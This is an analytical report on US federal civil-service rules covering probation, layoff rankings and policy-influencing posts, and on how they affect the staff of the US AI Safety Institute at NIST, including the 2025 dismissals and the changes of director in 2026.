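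The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, dismissed its probationers on 27 February 2025, reinstated them, and dismissed many again on 10 April, the day after the Fourth Circuit's decision. About 50 of them had completed their probation during those six weeks. Their lawyers argued that the department could no longer dismiss them without the full procedure, and it soon offered them their jobs back. As of March 2026, the department's other probationers were still waiting to hear whether the MSPB would treat them as a group.

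The same letters would be much harder to challenge now. Alsup could call OPM's reason false because the regulations required agencies to give one, but agencies can now give only a termination date. His finding that OPM exceeded its authority does not depend on the old regulations, so it would still apply if the Ninth Circuit upholds it. But probationers in a small unit could not rely on that finding if their department head independently decided to dismiss them all.

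### How much of a unit is exposed

How many people such a decision can reach depends on how recently the unit hired its staff. If nobody leaves, everyone who worked there a year ago has now completed a one-year period, so the share still exposed is the number hired in the past year divided by the current staff. That share is 50% in a unit that doubles every year and 100% in a unit less than a year old.

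If the probationary period is two years, a unit that doubles in size every year is four times as large as it was when the period began, so three quarters of its staff are still on probation. In a unit less than two years old, everyone is.

An established agency, by contrast, mostly hires to replace people who leave. If it replaces 8% of its staff each year, about 8% are exposed under a one-year period. Under a two-year period the share is 15% rather than 16%, because some of last year's recruits have already left. The table assumes that people leave at the same rate however long they have worked there. It includes a three-year period because NIST can set one for its permanent scientists and engineers.

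| Type of unit | One-year period | Two-year period | Three-year period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger than the period, all staff from outside government | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Doubles every year, nobody leaves | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Constant size, replaces a quarter of its staff each year | 25% | 44% | 58% |
| Constant size, replaces 8% of its staff each year | 8% | 15% | 22% |

According to press reports in early 2025, about 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff (15%) were on probation. An agency that replaced 8% of its staff a year and kept new hires on probation for two years would have about the same share. Other combinations would too, and NIST uses several lengths of probation. At the accident investigators' agency, the share was under 5%. A unit of 20 people with NIST's average share would have three probationers, but if it had hired everyone within the previous year, all 20 would be on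 probation.

The third row matters for an AI unit because the unit's exposure may never fall to an ordinary agency's level. If AI companies hire away a quarter of its evaluators every year, the unit has to keep replacing them, and each replacement starts a new period. A unit that stays at 20 people would normally have nine exposed under a two-year period. It could reduce that number by hiring fewer people, but then it would shrink.

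These figures give only the number of staff, but the newest staff may be the ones a unit needs most, since its specialists in language models tend to come from outside government. A unit that lost half its staff in a dismissal of probationers could therefore lose nearly all its ability to test models.

Shortening the probationary period would help a growing unit but not a brand-new one. A 2025 House bill, the Probationary Reduction for Employee Protections Act, would set a standard one-year period for new federal employees. In a unit that doubles every year, that would cut the share of excepted-service staff exposed to easy dismissal from 75% to 50%. In a unit's first year, all staff would still be exposed. Another 2025 House bill would let probationers who were dismissed and later returned resume the period where they left off.

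### The case for strict probation

The argument for making new employees easy to dismiss is old. The Pendleton Act of 1883 required a period of probation before any "absolute appointment", as OPM noted when it proposed the new appeal. The Civil Service Commission explained in 1884 that probation lasted six months, after which the appointee lost the job unless the government appointed him again. The automatic termination that Trump introduced in 2025 was therefore close to the original rule.

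Supporters see probation as the last part of the hiring test. This argument is stronger than usual for an AI institute, because direct hire skips an earlier part of the test, the rating and ranking of applicants.

There is also evidence that agencies have underused probation. In 1922 the Commission noticed that only about half of one percent of probationers failed, and suspected that managers were not assessing them closely. In 2005 the MSPB reported that supervisors tended to treat probationers as if they already had permanent jobs. It recommended that probationers' employment end automatically unless the agency certified that they would be an asset to the government. Rule XI follows that recommendation quite closely. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that some supervisors did not know when a probationary period was about to end, and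 others had not had time to see the person do every important part of the job.

A low failure rate in the first year could mean that the government had hired well. OPM also cited a 2024 survey in which 40% of federal employees said that poor performers in their unit usually stayed and kept underperforming, but that does not show that a stricter first year would have identified them. Still, removing a fully protected employee takes much more work, so it makes sense to require a decision while removal is easy.

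The dismissals of February 2025 did not follow this reasoning. The MSPB had wanted agencies to decide whether each person would be an asset, but Alsup found no mention in the government's records of poor performance by anyone dismissed under OPM's directive. He let agencies that had assessed a particular employee file a sworn statement of their reasons instead of the letter of correction. But the directive sorted people by whether their jobs were critical and how recently they had arrived. Those criteria do not test anyone's fitness, though they may be a quick way to cut the payroll. A manager who had used the year to identify the best recruits would have lost them along with the others.

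Rule XI requires a decision about each person, and an agency that follows the order's timetable would have to meet the employee and consider the work. But if a supervisor forgets the date, the agency now loses an employee who might be excellent, whereas the old default would have kept one who might be poor. A large agency can absorb either mistake. In an institute with one specialist in biological models, losing that person would do much more harm than keeping a poor employee, since finding a replacement could take months, if the agency may hire at all. The agency head can ask OPM to reverse such an error, but the rule gives the employee no way to make that request.

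## How safe are staff once the trial period is over?

Once an evaluator has completed the trial period, the agency needs a documented case to dismiss them for poor work or misconduct. But it can still abolish the post through a reduction in force (RIF). The RIF rules used to favour long service, so the newest staff usually left first. OPM's new rules, in force from 2 September 2026, rank people mainly by their recent performance ratings. That can help a highly rated recent recruit, but the ranking excludes anyone still on probation or trial. Since March 2026 the government has also been able to remove the usual protections from career staff whose posts it classes as influencing policy.

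### How a layoff works

An agency begins a reduction in force (RIF) by deciding which posts it no longer needs. Courts have long deferred to the executive on that judgement, as OPM's *Reduction in Force* (2026) noted when it proposed the new rules in March. It cited a 1900 Supreme Court decision that left questions of staff efficiency to department heads. The RIF rules therefore mostly govern who leaves once the agency has decided to cut posts.

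NIST's parent department, the Commerce Department, adds its own checks. Its *Reduction in Force (RIF), Transfer of Function, and Furlough Policy Handbook* (2025) requires NIST to get approval from the department's director of human resources before sending any notices. Managers must first consider alternatives, such as a hiring freeze or moving people into vacant posts. NIST needs special permission to send notices between 15 December and 3 January.

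The agency then identifies the competitive area. The Commerce Department divides NIST into more than 70 such areas, mostly by office or division and by career path. The scientists and engineers of the Quantum Measurement Division form one area, for example, so a physicist who loses a post there has no claim on a job in a different division.

Within each area, the agency groups interchangeable jobs into competitive levels. Two jobs share a level if they have the same pay band, occupation and working hours, and if the person in one could do the other within about 90 days. The agency decides this from the official job descriptions, not from each person's skills. The US institute classes most of its evaluators as information technology specialists, but it has also recruited a biologist and a social scientist, so it would have at least three levels. Some levels might contain only one person. If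 the agency abolishes that person's post, a good ranking doesn't help, because the level has nobody else to outrank.

When several people share a level, the agency ranks them on a retention register and releases them from the bottom up. It may make an exception and keep a lower-ranked person if no higher-ranked colleague could take over their duties within 90 days. An agency could probably use this exception to keep its only expert on hijacking attacks against AI agents, but it does not have to.

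An employee released in a layoff may have an assignment right, a claim to a lower-ranked colleague's job in the same area. The agency must give those who still have no job at least 60 days' written notice, though OPM can let it shorten this to 30. They can appeal within 30 days after the layoff takes effect.

### Seniority under the old rules

For layoff notices sent before 2 September 2026, agencies rank staff by four factors in a fixed order, starting with type of appointment (OPM, *Reduction in Force*, 2023). Career employees who have finished probation are in group I. Group II contains career-conditional employees (generally those with less than three years' service) and people still on probation in permanent posts. Group III contains term employees. Everyone in a higher group outranks everyone in a lower one, regardless of performance.

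Within each group, veterans with a serious service-connected disability rank first, then other veterans with preference, then everybody else. Length of service breaks ties. Good performance ratings count only as extra years of service. Most agencies add 20 years for a top rating, 16 for the next and 12 for a satisfactory one, averaged over the last three ratings.

NIST used a less generous scale. It had seven ratings, each worth between zero and ten extra years of service, and it added an employee's last three together. A scientist with 15 years' service, two ratings of Exceptional (ten years each) and one of Superior (eight) would have been credited with 43 years. An evaluator with 18 months' service and one Exceptional rating would have been credited with 11.5. NIST gave no credit for ratings from agencies with other appraisal systems, so a specialist who transferred from the Department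 of Energy received none for ratings earned there. New employees without a rating also received no credit, whereas most agencies assumed they had the most common rating in the area.

Most of the institute's recent recruits would have been in group III as term employees, ranked below every permanent colleague in the same level, even one hired a month earlier. The service calculation would therefore rarely have mattered to them.

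Term staff also had no assignment rights, but permanent colleagues could use theirs against them. One such right, bumping, let a released employee take the job of somebody in a lower group or veterans' category. Another, retreating, let the employee return to a job they had once held if a colleague with less service now had it. The displaced person could then displace somebody else. At NIST the job had to be in the same career path and no more than one pay band lower. The released employee also had to be able to do the work within 90 days, so few scientists could have bumped an AI evaluator out of a specialised job.

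OPM quoted a former federal employee who called the old regulations "the ultimate bureaucratic poison pill". OPM argued that agencies avoided RIFs because the process was slow and complicated and could remove strong performers while keeping weaker colleagues with longer service. About 317,000 federal employees left in 2025. By OPM's count, more than 92.5% resigned or left through voluntary programmes, and only a very small share left through RIFs.

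Some people who want a stronger civil service agree with much of this. *Public comment* (Menchaca, 2026), written for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, says the old rules fell hardest on newer employees, who often have the most marketable skills. It describes how returning veterans displaced women after the Second World War, with women's share of federal jobs falling from 38% in 1945 to 22% in 1950. It also cites a 1993 Congressional Budget Office report, which relayed an estimate that the Department of Defense disrupted about two employees for every job it abolished. An AI institute that has to lay off a few people would face the same problem, since its newest recruits may know the most about current models.

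### The new ranking by ratings

*Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026), a memo to agencies, describes the new ranking. Each agency now keeps one register for the competitive service and another for the excepted service. On each, it adds up points for an employee's last three performance ratings within four years: seven for each 5, the highest rating, five for each 4, three for each 3, and none for lower ratings. Veterans with a serious service-connected disability get five more points, and others with preference get three.

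If two people have the same total, a permanent employee with full career status ranks higher. If they are still tied, the one with longer service ranks higher. If their service is also equal, the agency may choose between them.

An employee with only one rating receives triple points for it. An evaluator who has just completed the trial period and has a single rating of 5 therefore has 7 × 3 = 21 points. A colleague of 15 years' standing with ratings of 5, 5 and 4 has 7 + 7 + 5 = 19. The newcomer ranks higher because the colleague's three ratings include a 4, while the newcomer has been rated only once.

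Suppose an institute has five evaluators in one competitive level and abolishes two of the posts. Only one of the five evaluators is a veteran, and none has a serious service-connected disability.

| Evaluator | Recent ratings | Points now | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term employee, 18 months' service, trial completed | 5 | 21 | 4th | 1st |
| Permanent employee, 15 years' service | 5, 5, 4 | 19 | 2nd | 2nd |
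| Permanent employee and veteran, six years' service | 4, 4, 4 | 15 + 3 = 18 | 1st | 3rd |
| Permanent employee, two years' service, probation completed | 5, 4 | 7 + 5 + 6 = 18 | 3rd | 4th |
| Term employee, eight months' service, still on trial | None | None | 5th | Not ranked |

The fourth evaluator has only two ratings, so the agency uses their average, six points. This ties the evaluator with the veteran, who ranks higher because of full career status.

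Under the old rules, both term evaluators would have left. Under the new rules, the agency can separate the employee in the trial period without ranking them, and then release the permanent employee with two years' service. It can instead keep the employee in the trial period and release the two lowest-ranked employees, one of whom is a veteran with six years' service.

OPM's treatment of veterans may be open to legal challenge. The underlying statute requires regulations that give "due effect" to tenure, veterans' preference, length of service and performance. According to OPM's own summary, the statute also entitles veterans who do acceptable work to preference "ahead of other competing employees". Yet Kupor tells agencies that a non-veteran with high enough ratings can outrank a veteran. A three-point bonus for veterans is hard to reconcile with a right to come first. Menchaca thought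 OPM's reading of "due effect" was sound but the statute was ambiguous. He expected a lawsuit but did not predict the result.

Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that opposes many of the administration's personnel policies, published a comment urging OPM to withdraw the proposal. It argues that Congress required objective factors in a reduction in force (RIF) to limit favouritism, and that those factors "distinguish a lawful RIF from a purge". Length of service is harder to manipulate than a rating, but it has little to do with whether somebody can find weaknesses in a new model. At an AI institute, layoffs based on length of service would therefore look fair but remove the wrong people, while layoffs based on ratings would be better aimed but easier for managers to abuse.

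### When one rating counts three times

The new system makes an evaluator's first rating unusually important. An evaluator rated 5 has 21 points, one rated 4 has 15, and one rated 3 has only 9. Unlike a long-serving colleague, a new evaluator cannot make up for one bad year with two good ones. The total therefore depends heavily on one manager's judgement, often made after a few months of work in a field where the government has little experience of what good performance looks like.

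OPM expects critics to worry that managers could mark people down to lay them off. According to FEDmanager's *OPM Releases New Guidance*, OPM responds in the final rule that it has added safeguards against using ratings to target individuals. Kupor lists some of them. An agency may count only ratings that have gone through all required reviews, and it must apply any cut-off date for new ratings consistently across the competitive area. These checks would make it harder to change a rating at the last minute, but they would do less to protect an evaluator whose only rating was unfairly low from the start.

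A second change could undo the advantage for recent recruits. From 6 August 2026, OPM no longer bans agencies from fixing in advance how many people can receive each rating, and it can require them to follow a standard distribution (Kupor, 2026, *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate*). NIST has its own pay and appraisal system, so the rule may not apply there directly. If the rule did apply, managers could not give most of their evaluators a 5, even in a unit that had hired only exceptional people.

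Menchaca warned that agencies might respond by giving nearly everybody a 3, and pointed to a precedent in a 1952 Senate report. Strict standards for the top rating had left more than 99% of federal employees rated "Satisfactory", so performance had almost no effect on layoffs.

If that happened again, the new ranking would work much like the old one. An evaluator with a single 3 and a colleague with three 3s would both have 9 points, so the tie-breakers would decide nearly every case. Permanent staff with full career status would outrank term staff, and longer service would count next. Even with no change to the RIF rules, the institute's newest evaluators would be back at the bottom.

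OPM bases its points on five rating levels, but NIST has seven, so an evaluator at NIST cannot work out an exact score without knowing how the agency converts its ratings. Kupor also acknowledges that statutes specific to an agency may set different requirements.

### Staff who are not ranked

Under the old rules, probationers in permanent posts competed with everyone else in a reduction in force (RIF). They ranked below established career staff but above all term employees, and the agency could not skip over them to reach somebody else. Now the agency can separate a probationer or trial employee for a RIF reason without calculating a score or trying to find them another job. It only has to send a shorter notice explaining that it did not rank them.

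The change may matter less than it seems, since an agency can already let new staff go by withholding the written certification required to keep them. Kupor tells agencies to use that procedure, rather than a RIF, when the reason for dismissal is that keeping the employee would not advance the agency's goals. But an agency that wants to cut posts no longer has to consider new staff in any set order, so in a unit where everybody is new, it can choose freely among them all.

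That freedom can also protect new staff, because an agency may keep a trial employee while laying off a ranked one. A department head who valued AI testing could therefore protect the institute's newest evaluators, which would have been difficult under the old rules, but their job security depends on who runs the department.

NIST's permanent scientists join the ranking only after probation, which can last three years. A term evaluator with a one-year trial can join two years sooner.

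| Type of appointment | Standing under the old rules | Standing since 2 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent competitive post, on probation | Group II, above all term staff | Not ranked |
| Permanent competitive post, probation completed | Group I or II, depending on length of service | Ranked by points; full career staff win ties |
| Term appointment of more than a year, on trial | Group III | Not ranked |
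| Term appointment of more than a year, trial completed | Group III, with no assignment right | Ranked by points alongside permanent staff; loses ties to full career staff |
| Excepted service, on trial | Usually group II, or III if time-limited | Not ranked |
| Excepted service, trial completed | Group I, II or III on a separate register | Ranked by points on a separate register; no automatic assignment right |
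| Temporary appointment of a year or less | Usually not ranked | Not ranked |

Term evaluators who complete the trial gain the most. They move from a separate bottom group into the same ranking as permanent staff. They also appear to gain the right to be assigned to another job, because OPM now gives it to the whole competitive-service group instead of only to groups I and II. But they must usually pass a skills assessment for the new job, unless they did much the same work within the previous five years and were rated at least 3 for it. The job must also be in the same competitive area, and a small institute has few other jobs to claim.

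Excepted-service staff have no automatic assignment right under either set of rules. An agency may choose to give them a comparable right, but only to jobs filled under the same hiring authority. That limit probably explains why OPM does not make the right mandatory. Each authority has its own purpose, and if laid-off excepted employees could claim any job nearby, they could enter the competitive service without having competed for a place in it. A visiting academic on an excepted appointment may therefore rank first on the register and still have no right to another job.

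### Closing a whole unit

A layoff ranking protects staff only if some of the jobs remain. An agency that wants to close an institute can make the institute its own competitive area and abolish every post in it.

Under the old rules, the smallest possible competitive area was a subdivision "under separate administration" in one local area. The Commerce Department interpreted separate administration as including the subdivision's authority over its own personnel, so a small team whose personnel decisions were made higher up might not have qualified. The new rules drop that requirement and allow any unit on the agency's official organisation chart to be a competitive area if it is clearly distinct in its operation, work, staff and supervision. NIST already had competitive areas as small as a single office, so the change may be smaller in practice than on paper.

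The institute would probably qualify if it appears on the official chart. It has its own teams and does work that nobody else at NIST does. The weakest part of its case is supervision, because the head of NIST is also the institute's acting director. The two name changes would not matter, since Kupor does not count renaming an office as a material change if the unit stays the same.

Because the area is drawn so narrowly, evaluators who lose their jobs cannot claim posts elsewhere in NIST. But the narrow boundary protects specialists in a partial cut, because staff from elsewhere in NIST cannot claim their posts.

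Menchaca supported the new ranking but warned that managers could still draw areas around the people they wanted to remove. He pointed out that agencies do not have to keep an official organisation chart, and that their personnel, accounting and procurement offices often use different ones. He recommended using the structure that agencies confirm each year for a government-wide staff survey, but OPM kept the organisation chart as the test. Kupor's guidance tells agencies not to manipulate boundaries to target employees, and only officials at an agency's headquarters may approve an area.

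OPM made one part of the rules stricter. An agency needs OPM's approval to create or materially change a competitive area shortly before a RIF. This used to apply to changes made less than 90 days before the RIF took effect. Since employees must normally get 60 days' notice, an agency could change the area and send out notices a month later without asking OPM. The rule now covers changes made less than 90 days before the date of the notices.

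If the agency will abolish every post in the area within 180 days, it can use a simpler procedure. The old rules had a similar provision, but agencies still had to release people by tenure group and veterans' category, so established staff stayed until last. Under the new provision, the agency does not need a register, and nobody in the area has a right to be assigned to another post. The agency must still give notice and find equivalent work for staff with certain reemployment rights after military service.

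The Commerce Department could close the institute this way in about five months, even if the institute did not already have its own competitive area. The department could create one, wait 90 days and then give 60 days' notice. If OPM approved the new area, the department could send notices at once, and if OPM also allowed the shorter notice period, all the staff could be gone 30 days later. Most of them would have little to appeal, because the department would not have ranked them and so could not have made errors in the ranking. They could still argue that the department had no genuine reason for the layoff, or that some of the posts had survived.

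The shortcut covers only closures that abolish every post, so the department could not use it while keeping a few favoured evaluators in the institute. But the department could move them out first. Managers may transfer an employee to a vacant post at the same pay without using RIF procedures, as long as the employee has not yet been selected for release. A department could also empty a unit gradually through such transfers, without anyone formally losing a job.

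Staff may also be at risk if the government moves their work. Until September, they generally had a right to move with it if they would otherwise lose their jobs, even when the work stayed within the same agency. That right now applies only to moves between agencies. If the Commerce Department gave AI testing to another of its bureaux, the evaluators would have no right to follow. If the government gave it to the Department of Energy, evaluators who spent at least half their time on it generally would have that right, unless the department already had a virtually identical function. This could soon matter to the institute, whose officials already report informally to a White House office.

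### Appeals against a layoff

An employee who receives a RIF notice dated 2 September 2026 or later appeals to OPM instead of the MSPB, and must argue that the agency broke a law or regulation. OPM again decides mainly on documents, but its *Reduction in Force Appeals* (2026) requires the agency to produce its complete record. Union agreements can offer another way to challenge a RIF, but NIST placed the evaluators it recruited in 2026 outside the bargaining unit.

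As with probation, nobody can challenge OPM's final decision in federal court. About 99% of the roughly 1,250 public comments opposed the change, according to Government Executive. OPM argues, as it does about probationers, that no statute gave the MSPB these appeals. Raymond Limon, the former MSPB member who criticised the probation rule, points to a 1980 law that let Foreign Service officers take RIF cases to the board. That law shows that Congress knew about these appeals and approved of them for one group, but not that it required them for everyone else, so OPM's argument seems stronger on this point.

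OPM's several roles are a more serious concern. In 2025 it advised agencies on their RIFs and ran many of them for a fee. It also approves new competitive areas and shorter notice periods. An evaluator whose layoff OPM had helped to plan would now have to appeal to OPM instead of the MSPB, which was slow but had not planned the layoffs it judged. Kupor says separate staff handle original decisions and appeals, but both groups work for the same director.

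### Posts that influence policy

A RIF removes posts, but the government can also make individual staff easier to dismiss. When Congress created the current system of protections in 1978, it left out excepted-service staff in posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character. In 1990 it extended the protections to most other excepted-service staff who had completed a trial period, but kept this exclusion. For decades the exclusion applied mostly to political appointees.

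In April 2024, under President Biden, OPM's *Upholding Civil Service Protections and Merit System Principles* (2024) provided that career employees who had earned protection would keep it if the government moved them into the excepted service against their will. The Trump administration reversed this with OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), which took effect on 9 March and created Schedule Policy/Career, the class for career posts that influence policy.

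The people in these posts remain career employees. Agencies still fill the jobs through the same hiring procedures, without regard to party, and existing bonuses and student loan repayments can continue. But an agency can dismiss them without the usual notice, chance to answer or appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). It also need not follow the separate procedure for poor performance, which normally gives people a chance to improve. In a reduction in force (RIF), an employee who had been moved from the competitive service would join the excepted-service register and lose the automatic right to be assigned to another job.

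In place of these protections, agencies must write internal policies against prohibited personnel practices, such as dismissing someone for their political affiliation. Those policies may discourage some abuses, but the agency that dismissed the employee would also enforce them.

A post's duties determine whether it falls in the class, so a technical job title would not exclude an evaluator. Somebody who runs tests and reports how often a model helps with a cyberattack does not obviously make or advocate policy. The case for including the institute's managers is stronger, because they choose which risks to test for, and it is also fairly strong for staff who draft guidelines or negotiate access agreements with AI companies. The 2020 order that created Schedule F, an earlier version of the class, treated drafting regulations and guidance as a sign that a post influenced policy. NIST's guidelines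 are voluntary, but that does not clearly exclude the people who write them.

Reclassification would make little difference to evaluators in their trial period, who have few protections to lose. It would matter more to the few people at the institute with long careers in government, who cannot be removed by dismissing probationers or letting terms expire. They are also best placed to rebuild the institute after it loses its newer staff.

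OPM argues that supervisors find it very difficult to remove people for poor performance or misconduct, and that career officials sometimes obstruct an elected president's policies. It also points out that federal employees had no right to appeal a dismissal until 1944, when Congress gave that right to veterans. In a 1963 case, a federal appeals court let an agency remove a man from a policy-making post because his superiors did not think he was suited to advancing their policies. Critics replied that the new class violates the laws that ended the spoils system. About 94% of the 40,500 comments OPM received opposed the proposal.

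OPM's best legal argument is that the wording of the exclusion does not distinguish between political and career employees. Its opponents rely on how the government applied that wording for more than forty years. The policy argument is harder for OPM to win when the job is AI testing. A president may reasonably want officials who carry out his policies, but a measurement of how dangerous a model is should not change with the administration. An evaluator who can be dismissed at will has a reason to soften an unwelcome result, even if nobody asks them to.

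Unions began suing in January 2025, soon after Trump ordered the government to revive the class. They argued that Congress had meant the exclusion for political appointees, and that the President could not override the 2024 rule without the usual public consultation. OPM has since consulted the public and replaced that rule, so the second argument is now much weaker. The lawsuits did not stop Trump from moving about 8,000 posts into the class in June 2026.

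People who already had full protection when the government moved them may have a further argument. In *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974), the Supreme Court recognised that a federal employee can have a constitutional interest in keeping a job, and that the government may not take that interest away without due process. A manager who came to the institute after ten years elsewhere in NIST could try to rely on that decision, but an evaluator whom NIST hired directly into the new class could not, because the job never came with that protection.

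## What happened to the staff of the US AI Safety Institute?

The US institute seems to have kept its evaluators through the mass dismissals of early 2025. Most of its staff were on probation that February, and journalists expected NIST to dismiss them. Two weeks later NIST dismissed 73 people, but Axios reported that none of them were technical staff. The institute has since changed directors repeatedly and lost other staff. It still tests models, though in June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing the results.

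### What journalists expected in February 2025

The institute was already short of leaders. Laurie Locascio had stepped down as director of NIST at the start of the year, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February. Insurance Journal (2025) credited Kelly with overseeing agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. A week later, the institute's staff did not attend an international AI summit in Paris.

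On 19 February, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff working on the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. Axios described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted" but did not say how many of its staff would be cut.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, was more cautious. It reported that some probationary employees had received verbal notice, but that officials had not decided how many would be dismissed, and that the institute's staff "could also face cuts".

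NIST had about 500 employees on probation, so the list of 497 people to be cut almost certainly covered all of them. This made the plan a serious threat to the institute. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that most of the institute's staff were still on probation and that the cuts might be fatal to it. He was probably right about what the plan would have done, since the institute was about fifteen months old.

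Some commentators then wrote as if the plan were settled. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, said that Trump had announced the 497 dismissals, though Axios had relied on unnamed sources. He also counted all of those staff as AI experts, though many of them managed semiconductor grants. He had better grounds for expecting job insecurity to make AI specialists reconsider working for the government, since a threatened dismissal can have that effect even if the agency never carries it out.

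### The 73 dismissals

In early March it was still unclear whether NIST would dismiss its probationary employees. House Democrats had written to the Commerce Department to object, according to *The Week of Mar 3, 2025* (2025), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. NIST had planned the dismissals for Friday 28 February but paused after a California judge ruled that OPM could not order dismissals at other agencies. Government Executive (2025) reported that NIST restarted the process the following Monday, 3 March.

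That day NIST dismissed 73 people, about 15% of the number Axios had expected and 2% of the agency's staff. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff, according to a second Axios report. NIST kept some CHIPS employees because the government was still paying companies. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) instead described the same 42 as people hired under the CHIPS Act. The Act let NIST recruit experts in several critical technologies, so a person hired under it did not necessarily work on chips.

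Axios did not report that any of the 73 people dismissed worked at the institute. If Axios was right that none of them were technical staff, the institute lost no evaluators that day. But the 31 people dismissed from outside the CHIPS offices could have included an administrator or policy adviser from the institute.

It is unclear why the number fell from 497 to 73. Howard Lutnick had just taken over the Commerce Department and had told senators at his confirmation hearing that NIST was an "essential hub of knowledge". The court ruling had also made it riskier for an agency to follow OPM's instructions without question. Somebody apparently sorted the probationers by the kind of work they did, which the rules did not require. NIST could have dismissed the evaluators as easily as the others.

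The 73 were probably back on the payroll within two weeks. The Maryland reinstatement order of 13 March covered NIST, according to AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025). The Commerce Department's acting general counsel, John Guenther, reinstated the department's dismissed probationers by letter on 17 March but put them on administrative leave (Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025)). They were paid but could not work, so NIST did not get their skills back.

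After an appeals court suspended that order on 9 April, Guenther told reinstated staff at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), another Commerce agency, in a memo that the department was restoring their original dismissal dates. Douglas and Volcovici, who saw the memo for Reuters, mentioned only NOAA staff as recipients. But Guenther had reinstated probationers across the department, so NIST's 73 probably received the same memo. Some of them may have been among the 50 or so Commerce employees who completed their probation during those weeks and later received offers to return.

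### Paid to resign

NIST lost far more people through voluntary departures than through dismissals. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that Kevin Stine, who runs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told an advisory board in January 2026 that the agency had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office. That is about a fifth of the staff NIST had in early 2025. The 73 dismissals, even if all of them stood, made up only about a tenth of the total.

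Many federal employees left through the deferred resignation programme. On 28 January 2025 OPM sent almost all of them an email with the subject line "Fork in the Road". Anyone who agreed to resign could keep their pay and benefits until 30 September and was exempt from the administration's order to return to the office full time. Agencies put most of those who accepted on leave, so they did little or no work before their resignations took effect. The offer excluded the armed forces, the postal service and posts in immigration enforcement and national security, and agencies could exclude other posts. It was due to close on 6 February, but a lawsuit kept it open until 12 February. About 75,000 people accepted, and many agencies repeated the offer in the spring.

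The programme could appeal to an AI evaluator for two reasons. OPM told employees that they could take another job during the paid period, subject to federal ethics rules, so an evaluator could join a company and draw two salaries for several months. OPM also told those who stayed that it could not promise that their jobs or agencies would survive. An evaluator six months into the job therefore had to choose between more than seven months' pay and a post that the government might end with little notice, while a colleague with 15 years' service had more protection to give up by leaving.

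The number of institute staff who accepted the offer is not known. Its terms alone suggest that it was most attractive to the people AI companies most wanted to hire.

NIST then offered early retirement and one-off payments to people who left voluntarily. Federal rules generally require at least 20 years' service for early retirement and three years for a payment. The institute had existed for less than two years, so its recruits from outside government could not have qualified for either.

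NIST's older units lost many staff. Its Computer Security Division had 95 federal employees in February 2025, more than any other division, and lost over 20% of them within a few months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The division's chief, Matthew Scholl, who had joined NIST in 2004, left on 30 April. The heads of two of its groups and about ten others left in the same round. The cryptography team lost only one person. The experienced staff who left the division had strong legal protection and chose to go, so changing the rules on probation would not have kept them.

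Stine's laboratory, which includes that division, lost about 89 people over the year and had 289 left. If it hired nobody that year, it lost nearly a quarter of about 378 staff. The institute is separate from the laboratory and reports directly to the head of NIST, so the 89 do not include its own losses, though the two can be confused because both work on AI. The departures still affected the institute indirectly, because NIST had told its advisory committee in June 2025 that the institute would collaborate with the laboratory's AI programmes, which now had fewer staff.

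### How many people the institute has

NIST does not give a headcount on the institute's web pages. By April 2024 the department had named seven leaders, including Kelly and Paul Christiano, and the institute was still building its technical teams. Meyer wrote in February 2025 that most of the staff were probationers but did not say how many people worked there. In July 2026 Transformer reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff, but gave neither number. The Associated Press called the US institute "tiny" that November.

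The institute's budget gives a rough upper limit on its number of NIST employees. The salaries in its 2026 advertisements for evaluators had a midpoint of about $160,000, and pensions, insurance and payroll taxes might add a third. At that cost, $10 million a year would pay for about 47 people if the institute spent nothing on computing, travel or its offices in Washington and San Francisco, so the true number is probably lower. Guest researchers and staff paid by other organisations would add to the total headcount.

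Five resignations would remove more than a tenth of the institute's staff and could close one of its six teams, but they would be hard to notice in NIST's total of 700.

### The directors of 2026

In April 2026, fourteen months after Kelly left, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the institute, but he was out of the job within days. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, so he knew how companies build the models the institute tests.

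Accounts of how this happened differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published by the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, gives the department's version, which is that it had selected somebody else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk relayed a Washington Post report that officials had asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Associated Press later wrote that officials had hired and then fired him.

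The difference matters little for his rights, because a person who has not yet started a federal job has no job to defend and a person four days into one has almost no protection. But it matters for recruitment. The institute needs people who have worked at the leading AI companies, and according to two accounts, it had now lost a director at least partly because he had worked at one of them.

Chris Fall replaced him. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and later worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. A Commerce Department spokesman introduced him in April as the institute's next director. On 20 July, Axios (2026) reported that he was resigning after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a department official described the appointment as having been interim from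 the start, though the department's April statement had not suggested this.

NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the institute's acting director. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director only two weeks earlier. Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, had reportedly spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post, and officials expected to name one in the coming weeks. The institute still had no permanent leader by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

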